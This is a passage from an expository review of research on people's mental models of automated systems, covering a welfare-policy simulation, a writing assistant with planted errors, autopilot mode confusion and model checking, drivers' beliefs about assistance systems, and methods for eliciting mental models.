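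The same four researchers tested the hypotheses on a harder task. In *Mental Models and Dynamic Decision Making in a Simulation of Welfare Reform* (Andersen, Maxwell and colleagues, 1994), 53 people, mostly master's students in public administration and social welfare, each managed a simulated welfare reform in a large county for twenty simulated years. They had to keep down a cost score, which was the cost of benefits and job training minus a bonus for every client who left the welfare rolls. A score of 100 meant that costs were the same as at the start. A good manager could halve them by the twentieth year, but only by spending heavily in the early years. The main measure combined the final score with the twenty-year average.

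Each participant received one of three kinds of training, then practised for 90 minutes and made a single graded run.

| Training | What participants received | Mean cost score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal loops | Increasingly detailed diagrams of the feedback loops behind the simulation | 105.3 |
| Time plots | Graphs of how the whole system behaved over time under five strategies | 104.3 |
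| Rules of thumb | A summary of the results of the same five strategies, with simple rules for what each would do | 94.9 |

The group with rules of thumb did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Scores on an 18-question test of causal knowledge did not correlate with performance. Knowledge of strategies correlated modestly with the final score (−0.36, where the negative sign means that more knowledge went with lower costs) but was unrelated to the average score over the twenty years. About half of the participants had already spent two days on a group version of the simulation, and they did no better than the newcomers.

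Andersen and colleagues called these results preliminary and the effects weak, on the border of statistical significance. Their knowledge tests are another reason for caution, even setting aside Richardson and colleagues' warning that asking people about their mental models distorts the answers. The causal-loop group answered 74% of the causal questions correctly and the rules-of-thumb group 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the three kinds of training than about the mental models they were meant to produce. It doesn't show how well someone who had really mastered the structure would do.

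The time-plot group had the same five strategies as the rules-of-thumb group, with much fuller information about each, but did about as badly as the causal-loop group, which had to find its own. So knowing which strategies worked doesn't by itself explain why the rules-of-thumb group did best. The time-plot group had to interpret the graphs themselves, whereas the rules-of-thumb group was given a usable interpretation.

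### A writing assistant with planted errors

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, compared functional and structural models of an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people with little understanding of such tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing Tab showed participants up to five ways to continue the text, generated by a large language model, a program that predicts likely continuations. Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also covered how the assistant produced and filtered its suggestions, and how the letter's existing text affected those suggestions. The researchers arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a grammatical or spelling error.

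The researchers expected the longer video to help people catch these errors, partly because earlier studies had found benefits from explaining AI systems. The video did improve understanding. For example, 79% of those who watched it knew that the program filtered its suggestions before showing them, against 21% of the others. Yet the letters written by the longer-video group contained more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, a moderately large difference of two thirds of a standard deviation. Of the suggestions this group accepted, 22.6% contained errors, against 14.6% for the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Both figures are well below the 40% expected from choosing suggestions at random, so both groups were avoiding errors to some extent.

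In most other respects the two groups behaved alike, asking for, accepting and editing suggestions at similar rates. The researchers who rated the letters found no reliable difference in relevance, flow or tone. Those with the longer video found the assistant somewhat easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one plausible interpretation, that the explanation may have made the program seem competent and so led people to trust it too much. Their interviews do not show whether this is correct. Participants in both groups said they had noticed errors, and nobody described letting one through. The researchers also suggest that people who had watched the longer video may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its spelling.

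Another, simpler explanation is that the groups differed in native language. Two thirds of the group that watched the short video were native speakers of English, compared with only 42% of the group that watched the long one. Rismani and colleagues found that native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted. But once they included language in the analysis, the difference between the videos was no longer significant either, and they report no such check for errors in the finished letters. Their pilot study with eight people had found the opposite, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the structural group and 22% of those accepted by the functional group. The evidence of harm is therefore rather weak, while the failure to find the expected benefit is easier to believe.

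### When structural knowledge is worth having

Kieras and Bovair's principle accounts for much of the disagreement. On the phaser panel, people could work out the right action from the diagram in a few steps, because power either reached a component or did not, it arrived at once, and each control had one place on the path. The best welfare policy depends on how strong each effect is and how long it takes, as well as on the feedback loops shown in a diagram. Few people could keep track of twenty years of such effects in their heads, especially if Norman was right that people have little ability to run their mental models. The computer could, and the rules of thumb gave people its results.

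The comparison groups also had different needs. The rote group on the phaser panel knew the procedures but not the reasons for them, and were at a loss when an accumulator first failed. The welfare managers with rules of thumb had advice prepared for the exact simulation they were running. Andersen and colleagues did not report introducing a recession or a cut in the training budget halfway through. If they had, the rules might have failed and understanding the loops might have been more useful, just as the diagram was most useful for malfunctions. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested it.

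In the writing task, knowing how the program worked was almost irrelevant to catching the errors. People spot a misspelled word because they know how to spell it. Knowing that a language model produces likely continuations does not help them tell which of five suggestions contains a mistake, especially when the mistakes come from a separate instruction to insert them. Hearing that the program filtered its suggestions might even have led people to think the suggestions had already been checked.

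On Kieras and Bovair's principle, the longer video should have made no difference to the errors, so any harm it did needs another cause, such as too much trust, divided attention or the uneven share of native speakers. The phaser experiment offers a faint parallel to overtrust, because some people reported that the device was unworkable when they had not pressed the button. They too seem to have relied on what they thought they knew when a quick check would have corrected them.

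Changing the display may help more with errors of this sort than explaining the mechanism. Rismani and colleagues recommend features that show the quality of a suggestion or prompt the writer to reflect. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a simulation game about long economic cycles, in which players scored better after the researchers changed the screen and pointed out which information mattered.

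A fairer test of structural knowledge would plant errors that people could anticipate from how the assistant works. The assistant received only the letter and the writer's typed instructions, not the job advertisement. Someone who understood this could infer that any detail it supplied about the employer was invented, and would have a reason to check "your award-winning support team" against the advertisement. If Kieras and Bovair's principle holds for writing assistants, people who watched the longer video should catch more such errors.

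## When the operator's model and the automation diverge

An airliner's autopilot, unlike the phaser panel and the writing assistant, can change what it is doing without anyone pressing a key. Pilots therefore have to keep track of what it is doing as well as understand how it works. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Many surprises involve modes, settings that govern how the system behaves. For example, an autopilot has one mode for climbing at a fixed rate and another for holding an altitude. Mode confusion is an automation surprise caused by the operator being wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode does.

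In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro separates two main causes: an inadequate mental model and inadequate information about the state of the automation. The two need different remedies, since a person can have a good mental model and still lack situation awareness. For example, someone who comes home to a cold house because they have never heard of the heating's holiday mode needs an explanation, but someone who knows about the mode and doesn't know that a family member has switched it on needs an indicator light and has to look at it.

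### The climb past 5,000 feet

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an incident that Palmer reported from a NASA study. For the study, 22 crews from airlines used simulators of two airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88, to fly lifelike missions lasting two hours.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a set rate, and in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. In either mode the climb would continue indefinitely, so the pilot selects an altitude to stop at, which arms a function called altitude capture. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarms the capture. Once the aircraft reaches the altitude, the autopilot switches to altitude hold.

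One crew was at 2,100 feet and had clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain changed to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. Any earlier, this would only have changed the rate of climb, but now it took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. Because the capture was already disarmed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and intervened. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

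The captain's diagnosis was wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed. The error suggests a faulty mental model, but the captain also had little information. The only sign that the capture had disarmed was that one small window on the display went from "ALT" to blank, and the captain had a tenth of a second to notice. Even a pilot who understood the autopilot perfectly might have turned the wheel at that moment.

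### Two machines side by side

Rushby described the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as two state machines. A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the rules for how each event moves it between them. The autopilot's machine records the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. The pilot's machine records only whether the pilot believes the capture is on. Six events can occur: the pilot can select vertical speed, select airspeed, select altitude hold or press the capture button, and the aircraft can near or reach the selected altitude.

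When the aircraft nears the target altitude, the autopilot starts levelling off and disarms the altitude capture. In the pilot's mental model, however, nothing changes at that point, and the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it.

Rushby then stated what it means for the two to agree. The pilot should believe the capture is on exactly when the autopilot is set to stop the climb, which is the case if the capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off. Writing B for the pilot's belief, A for "armed" and L for "levelling off", the condition is B = (A or L). The captain's simulated flight, reduced to its essentials, goes like this:

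| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed (A) | Pilot believes capture is on (B) | Does B = (A or L)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

When the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the autopilot changes in a way that the pilot's model leaves out, but the pilot still predicts correctly that the aircraft will level off. The omission does no harm until the pilot touches the speed wheel. A good mental model leaves out details that the operator doesn't need, so Rushby did not simply list the differences between the pilot's model and the automation. The difficulty is finding the omissions that matter.

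Rushby gave both machines to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford University. It applies every possible event to the starting state, then to each resulting state, and continues until the condition fails or no new states appear. This exhaustive search is loosely called model checking. Murφ produced the sequence in the table in 0.24 seconds. Crews in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations of events, whereas the search covers them all, although for a much simplified pilot and aircraft.

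The search also exposed problems with the remedies. Leveson and Palmer had proposed leaving the capture armed until the autopilot goes into altitude hold. With that change, a pilot who selected altitude hold partway through a climb would unintentionally disarm the capture. Leveson and Palmer had checked their version by hand and had not reported this problem. Rushby corrected it and ran the search again, which showed that the aircraft would keep levelling off even if the pilot pressed the capture button to cancel the capture. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling off, and the program checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

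So far, the imaginary pilot had a faulty model but a perfect memory. To represent missing information, Rushby added an event that could at any time reverse the pilot's belief about the capture, as if the pilot had misremembered. Mismatches between the two machines then appeared everywhere. Rushby next added a light that came on whenever the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the two machines matched after every pilot action. This result depends heavily on the pilot always checking the light. The simulated airliner already had a similar indicator, the window that went blank.

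### What the search assumes about the pilot

The search establishes that a pilot with this particular mental model would eventually get a surprise. It does not show that any pilot has that model, which Rushby made up from what seemed plausible. Rouse and Morris had given a similar warning about manual control, writing that even when an assumed mental model predicts people's performance well, one cannot safely conclude that it is the real one. If the search finds no surprises, that means only that the design fits the model the analyst thought of. Rushby also did not know whether the description of the autopilot matched the real one, and the method ignores lapses of attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model under pressure. The two machines also do not represent how much time passes between events, so a gap of a tenth of a second looks the same as one of ten minutes. *Example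 of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the search with a simulation that does include time.

Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, replied that an individual pilot's model hardly matters, because most of the surprises in the literature come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. He argued that a generic model is enough to detect such designs, and suggested building one by starting from the instruction manual and simplifying it the way experience simplifies operators' own models. According to Javaux, operators forget rules that seldom apply and merge rules that resemble each other. The resulting model would still be an assumption, but it would depend less on the analyst's guesswork.

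In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed questionnaires from 178 airline pilots, each of whom explained three incidents in which working automation had done something unexpected. In one, air traffic control assigned a lower altitude just as the autopilot was beginning to capture the old one. The pilot entered the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing. Of the 89 pilots who received this case, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable ones. In another case, an aircraft missed its altitude restrictions during a programmed descent, and only 21% of pilots gave consistently acceptable explanations.

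The captains did not explain the incidents measurably better than the first officers, although they averaged more than 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, compared with about 2,100 for the first officers, and rated the flight management system as more understandable. This gives Rushby's view some support, because a design that is unclear to pilots after thousands of hours is probably hard to understand. But about half of the pilots could explain the altitude incident, so an accurate model of it is possible. A pilot who can explain an incident on paper might still fail to anticipate it in the cockpit.

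Some researchers would object to looking for the model in one pilot's head. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts accounts based on individual cognition with accounts based on distributed cognition, in which people and their equipment make sense of a situation together. Rushby's method could accommodate part of the distributed view, since Rushby proposed extending it to several operators, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller with different models of the same situation.

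### Learning by hand and learning by watching

Practice without the automation might give pilots a good model of it, even if hours of flying with it don't. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this with eighteen people. Some steered a cursor to follow a moving target on a screen, while others watched a simulated autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor's response to the controls changed, so whoever was steering had to act further in advance. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change.

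Kessel and Wickens describe the design in *The Internal Model*, an earlier conference report. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another watched first and then steered, and a control group watched for all six days. The first day of each three-day period was for training. On the other two days, participants tried to detect about five changes in each of fifteen trials.

People who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than people who watched. People who had steered first also monitored better than people watching for the first time. General familiarity with the laboratory cannot easily explain this, because the control group had just as much practice and did not improve between its first three days and its next three. Practice at watching gave people only a small advantage when they later steered, and it was gone by the second test day.

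People who steered the cursor could feel in their hands how much correction it needed, and could nudge it to test a suspicion. They could do neither once they became monitors, so they must have learned something they could still use when only watching. Kessel and Wickens inferred that people who had steered first relied on different perceptual cues from people who had only ever watched. The experiment does not show what those cues were or what form the mental model took, and each group had only six people. *Lessons Lost*, MITRE's review of failure detection research, also describes earlier findings that pointed the other way, seeming to favour automatic over manual control.

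Hand-flying should therefore help most when the automation handles a problem that pilots also meet in manual flight. In the easiest of the incidents that Mauro and colleagues used, an aircraft turned too sharply towards the radio beam that marks the approach to a runway, and flew through it. A pilot flying by hand can make the same mistake, and 83% of the pilots who received this case gave only acceptable explanations. Altitude capture, however, has no counterpart in manual flight, so hand-flying would not teach a pilot that turning a wheel at the wrong moment cancels it.

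### What drivers believe about their cars

Drivers now face similar difficulties with far less training. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it behind slower traffic, and lane keeping assistance steers to keep it in its lane. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied a search like Rushby's to a vehicle specification and found 52 transitions where the interface may be ambiguous, which can leave the driver unsure of the system's state.

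A driver can also be unaware that a mode exists. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that, according to a manufacturers' equipment catalogue, all came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. Although owners were wrong more often about lane keeping, they were no less confident, with 77.5% very or fully confident of that answer, compared with 73.4% for cruise control. Confident owners who were right often said they had used the feature or that the dealer had explained it. Doubtful owners who were wrong disproportionately said they had never tried it or had no prior information.

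These figures probably understate the confusion. Because every car in the sample had both features, an owner who guessed "yes" each time would have scored perfectly. The survey also could not detect drivers who think their car has a feature it lacks, which is probably the more dangerous mistake.

Drivers who know their car has driver assistance systems may still misunderstand them. Nees, Sharma and Herwig (2021), in *Some Characteristics of Mental Models of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, interviewed drivers and found gaps in what they knew about the systems' hardware, software and limits. Feedback from the car, the lack of it, and the limits drivers had run into all influenced their ideas. Some drivers saw a deliberate purpose in features that the designers had probably chosen arbitrarily.

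Experience corrects some errors in an operator's mental model. In a study by Beggiato and colleagues, fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved steeply at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 115 miles, but they seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) summarises that study and reports another, which followed 39 new owners for six months and tested them six times. The test included questions on whether the system reacts to a traffic cone in the road (it does not) and what it might do if the car ahead disappears around a bend. Scores rose, mainly because the owners learned more about the system's limits. Six months of ordinary driving probably exposed them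 to more of those limits than a single route would have.

A designer could instead make the automation's limits easier to recognise. In *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2003) proposed using drivers' existing mental models as templates for cruise control. Drivers already treat keeping a speed, following a car and braking hard as separate skills, and switch between them according to what they see. If the automation's limits fall where drivers would switch anyway, drivers have less to learn about the automation.

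### From beliefs to braking

The evidence that more accurate mental models make drivers safer is mixed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* reports a simulator study of 78 drivers. Researchers used screening and training to form groups with weak and strong models of adaptive cruise control. Drivers with weak models were slower to react, or less likely to react at all, in some situations the system could not handle, though the groups differed by only a modest amount of information. But when Carney and colleagues put 30 of their new owners through similar situations, the owners' test scores did not predict how they responded.

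The two results are compatible. The earlier researchers had deliberately created a wide gap between their groups, and the drivers with strong models had just learned about the limits. The differences were probably smaller among ordinary owners, and thirty people are too few to detect a weak relationship. A driver can also know that cruise control may miss a stopped car and still not be looking when one appears.

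In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined what drivers do when automation fails without warning. Forty-five people each supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed on five simulated city commutes. For 22 of them, the system worked almost perfectly. The other 23 met five situations per drive that it could not handle, each with a four-second warning to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier behind it, while the display still showed the automation as active.

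| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Did not intervene before the speed sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the announced limits reacted significantly faster. They also trusted the system less and looked more often at the instruments, although both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time. A system that monitored drivers' gaze and warned them when they looked away too long did not prevent the collisions.

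Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering a system's limits adjusts trust and improves intervention, but their two conditions differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. They ran the conditions as separate studies several months apart, and the drivers who would encounter the limits already trusted the system less before their first drive. More of these drivers also drove every day (35% against 14%). The researchers did not measure what drivers believed about how the system worked, so the drivers may have built a better model of what it could not do or simply become used to taking over.

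## How researchers find out what model a person holds

Nkusi and colleagues would have needed elicitation to learn what their drivers believed about the car. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a mental model so that others can examine it. In Norman's notation, it produces C(M(t)), the researcher's description of the user's model, which depends on both the user and the procedure.

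Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, sort the methods into four families. In the first, researchers guide what participants say, using interviews or open-text questions. In the second, participants lead by thinking aloud or teaching the system to someone else. In the third, they give structured judgments, such as ratings and predictions. In the fourth, they produce an object, such as a drawing or a set of sorted cards. The methods rest on different assumptions about what counts as a mental model, so their results are hard to compare.

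### What each method takes for granted

In an interview, the researcher asks the participant to explain how a system works, often while the participant is not using the system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, lists structured interviews among the typical ways to learn about users' models of computer systems, along with probing questions asked while people do some other task. An interviewer assumes that participants have an answer and can put it into words. Rouse and Morris cite process control operators who did not do what they said they would do, perhaps because they were describing what they thought they should do. People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and someone who has never wondered how the system works can make up an answer on the spot.

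Thinking aloud, which Norman used in his calculator research, relies less on memory because people say what is on their minds while they work. But the researcher has to assume that people can put their thoughts into words accurately. Rouse and Morris warn that describing a mental picture aloud may distort it severely. Air traffic controllers, for example, had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic. A transcript also shows what people are thinking about but reveals little about how they think, so Rouse and Morris considered transcripts better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

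In teach-back, participants explain the system as if to a learner. This produces a more connected account than scattered remarks do, but participants may add some of the connections while trying to teach well. Participants can also draw what they believe, which doesn't require words. Sanchez and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Lee in which people drew the environment around a voice assistant such as Alexa. A drawing can show where someone thinks their speech goes after it leaves the room, but it is poorly suited to conditional beliefs. Doyle and Ford would call the drawing a cognitive map, which is evidence about a mental model rather than the model itself.

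In card sorting, people group cards that name a system's parts or functions. The researcher assumes that people group things they think are related, but the piles don't show what the relation is. A driver might pair cruise control with lane keeping because both use a camera, or because their buttons are next to each other. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, distinguish between methods that only collect the elements of a person's model, methods that also find which elements the person connects, and methods that find the direction of each connection. An ordinary card sort shows that a person connects two things, but not which one they think affects the other.

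On comprehension scales, people rate how well they understand a system. Hoffman and colleagues have proposed such measures for explainable AI. The scales depend on people being able to judge their own understanding, but owners in the driver assistance survey were no less confident about the feature they were wrong about more often.

A prediction test avoids self-assessment by scoring people on how well they guess what a system will do with a given input. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested whether people could predict how a high-performing image classifier would label particular images. A high score on such a test doesn't always show knowledge of the system. With an accurate classifier, someone can do well by recognising the dog in a photograph and answering "dog", so the images that the classifier gets wrong are much more informative.

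Researchers can also measure how well people do a task with the system's help. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han and colleagues (2026) used question answering across languages. Users developed better models with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language, mainly by relying on surface signs of error. Whether this counts as a mental model depends on the definition. Someone who has learned to distrust a garbled sentence can predict that the translation is wrong but may not know how the system produces translations. This person has only part of a mental model by Rouse and Morris's definition, which requires explanations as well as predictions, and has no mental model by Carroll and Olson's.

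### One user of a spam filter

In a hypothetical example, three researchers want to know what a woman thinks her email spam filter does. She has had the same account for years. The filter moves a message to the junk folder only if the sender is a stranger and the message contains sales words such as "free" or "winner".

The first interviews her. She says the filter looks for sales words, so the researcher writes down a word rule.

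The second researcher asks her to think aloud as she goes through her junk folder. She says "Never heard of them" of several messages, and "Well, I've never written to them" of one from a new dentist. She doesn't mention the words in the messages. The researcher writes down that she thinks the filter catches mail from strangers, but some of her remarks may be her own reasons for deleting messages, not beliefs about the filter.

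In the third, she reads 20 messages, five of each of four kinds, and predicts where the filter will put each one. The table shows the four kinds and what someone following each rule would predict.

| Message | What the filter does | Word rule predicts | Stranger rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender, sales words | Inbox | Junk | Inbox |
| Known sender, no sales words | Inbox | Inbox | Inbox |
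| Stranger, sales words | Junk | Junk | Junk |
| Stranger, no sales words | Inbox | Inbox | Junk |

Either rule gets 15 of the 20 right. If the third researcher reports only that she scored 75%, nobody can tell which rule she used, or whether she used one at all. Her individual answers would be more useful, because only the stranger rule puts a plain message from a stranger in the junk folder.

Schrills and Franke object to prediction scores because a score does not show which mistaken belief caused the errors. They distinguish three faults in a model. It can lack an element that matters, include one that doesn't, or relate its elements wrongly. Suppose another user knows that the filter considers both the sender and the wording, but thinks that either is enough for it to flag a message. Her model is wrong only in how it relates the two elements, but she would get just 10 of the 20 predictions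 right. She would score lower on this test than people who know about only one of the elements.

Schrills and Franke propose having people state the rules. In their example, participants see patient profiles and the diagnoses of a mock AI system whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. Participants then assemble rules from lists by choosing a condition that makes the rule apply, a second condition that must also hold, and whether meeting both makes the diagnosis more or less likely. The researcher counts the correct elements, the missing ones and the correct relations. In the email example, a participant would choose "the sender is a stranger", "the message contains sales words" and "junk becomes more likely". Schrills and Franke left testing to later work. The method could distinguish the two users, but it can't record a belief that isn't on the lists.

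The interviewer and the observer may both be right. The woman may believe both rules and use them on different occasions, like the novices who explained a drying towel one way and an evaporating puddle another. Rouse and Morris thought it very likely that mental models are not static and do not have a single form. They recommended combining methods to offset the weaknesses of each, but considered the chance of capturing a model completely "rather remote".

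### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers can also infer people's beliefs from what they do. Kessel and Wickens, for example, concluded that people who had steered a cursor relied on different cues from people who had only watched. Rouse and Morris considered that a good experiment, but thought such results give only indirect evidence about the form of a model. Performance also depends on what people perceive and how they carry out a response, and the experiment does not separate these from the effect of the model.

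When people clearly see what the display shows and the response is very simple, a researcher can use regression to find how their actions depend on the display, and infer their mental model from that. Rouse and Morris cite four studies that did this, and in each the inferred model differed systematically from the true model of the system. Most tasks don't meet these conditions, so control engineers usually adjusted an assumed model until it matched real operators' performance.

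Rouse and Morris warned that a model that matches operators' performance is not necessarily the one they hold, because there are infinitely many imperfect models and several may imply the same performance. There is only one candidate if the operators' model is perfect, and an engineer can find it by analysing the machine.

The junk folder shows how this can happen. Suppose two people each spend a minute every evening looking through it for lost messages. One believes there is a 1 in 10 chance that it contains a message they want, and that missing the message would cost 30 minutes of trouble. The other puts the chance at 1 in 100 but the trouble at 300 minutes. If p is the believed chance and L the cost of a missed message, the expected saving from looking is p × L:

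- 1/10 × 30 minutes = 3 minutes
- 1/100 × 300 minutes = 3 minutes

Two people might each spend a minute every evening checking an automated filter for mistakes because doing so saves them more than a minute. Both would stop if checking took more than three minutes. One thinks the filter makes ten times as many mistakes as the other thinks, but a researcher who knew only their habits couldn't tell which person held which belief.

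Behaviour would distinguish the two people if the researcher fixed the stakes, for example by telling both that a missed message would lose them 30 minutes. Looking would still save the first person 3 minutes but the second only 18 seconds, so the second should stop looking. This fits Rouse and Morris's generalisation from the literature that inference from behaviour works best when the task leaves people little choice about how to act, because their models then have to fit the task. They also concluded that verbal methods work best when people knowingly use the model as part of the task, as when solving a physics problem. Someone dealing with a spam filter has plenty of choice and seldom thinks about the filter, so neither method works at its best.

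Games could be a useful middle case, since they have fixed rules and usually a clear goal. Gero and colleagues used surveys and thinking aloud to study players' mental models of AI in a cooperative word-guessing game. They found that players tended to revise their models when something anomalous happened. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers can learn what players think from the record of play as well as from what players consciously report. But a player might make a strange move because they hold a false belief about the AI or because they want to see what it will do.

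### Does asking change the answer?

Richardson and colleagues proposed a "mental model uncertainty principle", which holds that researchers cannot elicit a person's mental model directly without distorting it. They argue that people learn something from any direct, guided procedure about what the researchers are looking for, and respond accordingly. The principle covers people's goals, their strategies and the information they attend to, as well as their beliefs about how the system works.

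Nine years earlier, Rouse and Morris had suggested an uncertainty principle with a different mechanism. They compared a mental model to a particle in physics, whose position and momentum nobody can measure perfectly at once. The model's current state corresponds to the position, and how it is changing corresponds to the momentum. Studying the current model thoroughly interferes with its development, while studying it less thoroughly leaves more doubt about its current state. They stressed that this was a conjecture.

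The two principles describe different problems. Suppose a researcher asks the woman with the spam filter whether it takes account of who sent a message. She may say yes because the question suggests it but still believe in her word rule, which is the distortion Richardson and colleagues had in mind. Or the question may persuade her, so that her answer is accurate but her model is no longer the one the researcher wanted to study. A later prediction test could help distinguish these cases, since she would use the word rule in the first and take account of the sender in the second.

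Methods differ in how much they suggest to participants. The lists of Schrills and Franke probably suggest the most, because they name possible elements of the answer, including some the participant may never have considered. Cards for sorting also name the elements. An open interview question suggests less, and a blank sheet of paper less still, although both imply that there is something to explain. A prediction test names no elements, but an alert participant who sees two messages that differ only in the sender could infer that the sender matters. Records of ordinary use suggest the least if people don't know they are being studied, but they are also compatible with the most explanations, as the junk folder example showed.

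Repeated testing may also change the mental model being measured. Carney and colleagues tested new car owners six times in six months. A question about whether the car reacts to a traffic cone may have led some owners to watch what it did near one, so some of the improvement could have come from the test.

Researchers sometimes influence a person's model on purpose. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) distinguishes between mapping a mental model, activating it and evaluating its content. Activating a model can help show whether it affects behaviour. But in a study meant only to map what people believe, a question that activates one of several models could make it look like the only one they have.

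Measurement may still be possible. Andersen and colleagues, who proposed the principle, call the parts of a mental model "measurable" in their paper on the welfare experiment. In physics, the product of the two uncertainties cannot fall below a fixed value, but Rouse and Morris could see no psychological counterpart to that value. Without one, the principle gives a reason to expect distortion but sets no minimum for it.

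Some distortion also cancels out when groups are compared. If the questions raise everyone's score by 10 points, a difference of 15 points between two groups will still be 15. Comparisons go wrong when the questions help one group more than another. In the welfare experiment, for example, people who had just studied diagrams of feedback loops might have guessed the purpose of the causal questions more easily. A researcher can check for some effects by questioning only half of the participants before the task. If the two halves then behave differently, the questions have affected their behavior. If they behave alike, people may still have tailored their answers, which the researcher could investigate by varying the wording.

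The principle is therefore best taken as a warning about error, which can be large when a method supplies the concepts it is supposed to find. It does give researchers reason to doubt that they can discover a person's one true model. Rouse and Morris had already advised giving up that hope and judging research on mental models by how useful it is for design and training.

### What researchers on AI do in practice

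Researchers studying AI systems often choose a method for reasons other than their definition of a mental model, although the definition should presumably guide the choice. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI. They found that the kind of system and the research community's habits influenced the choice of method more than theory did, particularly in research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles.

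Findings about different systems are hard to compare when researchers use different methods to study them. If researchers mostly gave drivers questionnaires and mostly gave users of image classifiers prediction tests, drivers might seem to have richer beliefs only because the researchers had asked them what they believed.

Some of the 88 studies evaluated how well people understood a particular system, while others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems. The woman with the email account might say that spam filters in general follow the word rule but that her own follows the stranger rule. Two researchers with different goals could therefore both describe her beliefs accurately and still seem to disagree.

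Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy also found that the familiar division between functional and structural models did not cover everything the studies assumed. Some studies allowed for analogies, and some for anthropomorphic ideas, in which people think of the system as being like a person. A user who compares the filter to a doorman checking a guest list has said something about how it treats strangers, but might get no credit for it on a test of structural knowledge. The review ends with nine guidelines intended to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and make research on the subject more transparent and comparable.

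The workshop proposal of Sanchez and colleagues leaves five questions open:

- Can researchers meaningfully compare elicited models within and across studies, and what do the different methods assume?
- How do current AI systems challenge existing ideas about mental models, and which methods suit them?
- What distinguishes a mental model from a folk theory, a schema, sensemaking or anthropomorphism?
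- How can researchers capture a model that keeps changing as the person uses the system?
- What does elicitation contribute to design, and could designers learn the same things in another way?

The third and fifth resemble the doubts that Rouse and Morris raised in 1985 about whether the concept was worth having. The second is newer, because generative AI systems are opaque and increasingly act for their users across files, applications and the web. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out. The belief could lead the programmer to accidentally send sensitive data to another company. A general interview about the agent might never uncover it, while a direct question about .gitignore could hint that something is wrong. Asking which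 files in a folder the agent can open might reveal the belief with less of a hint.

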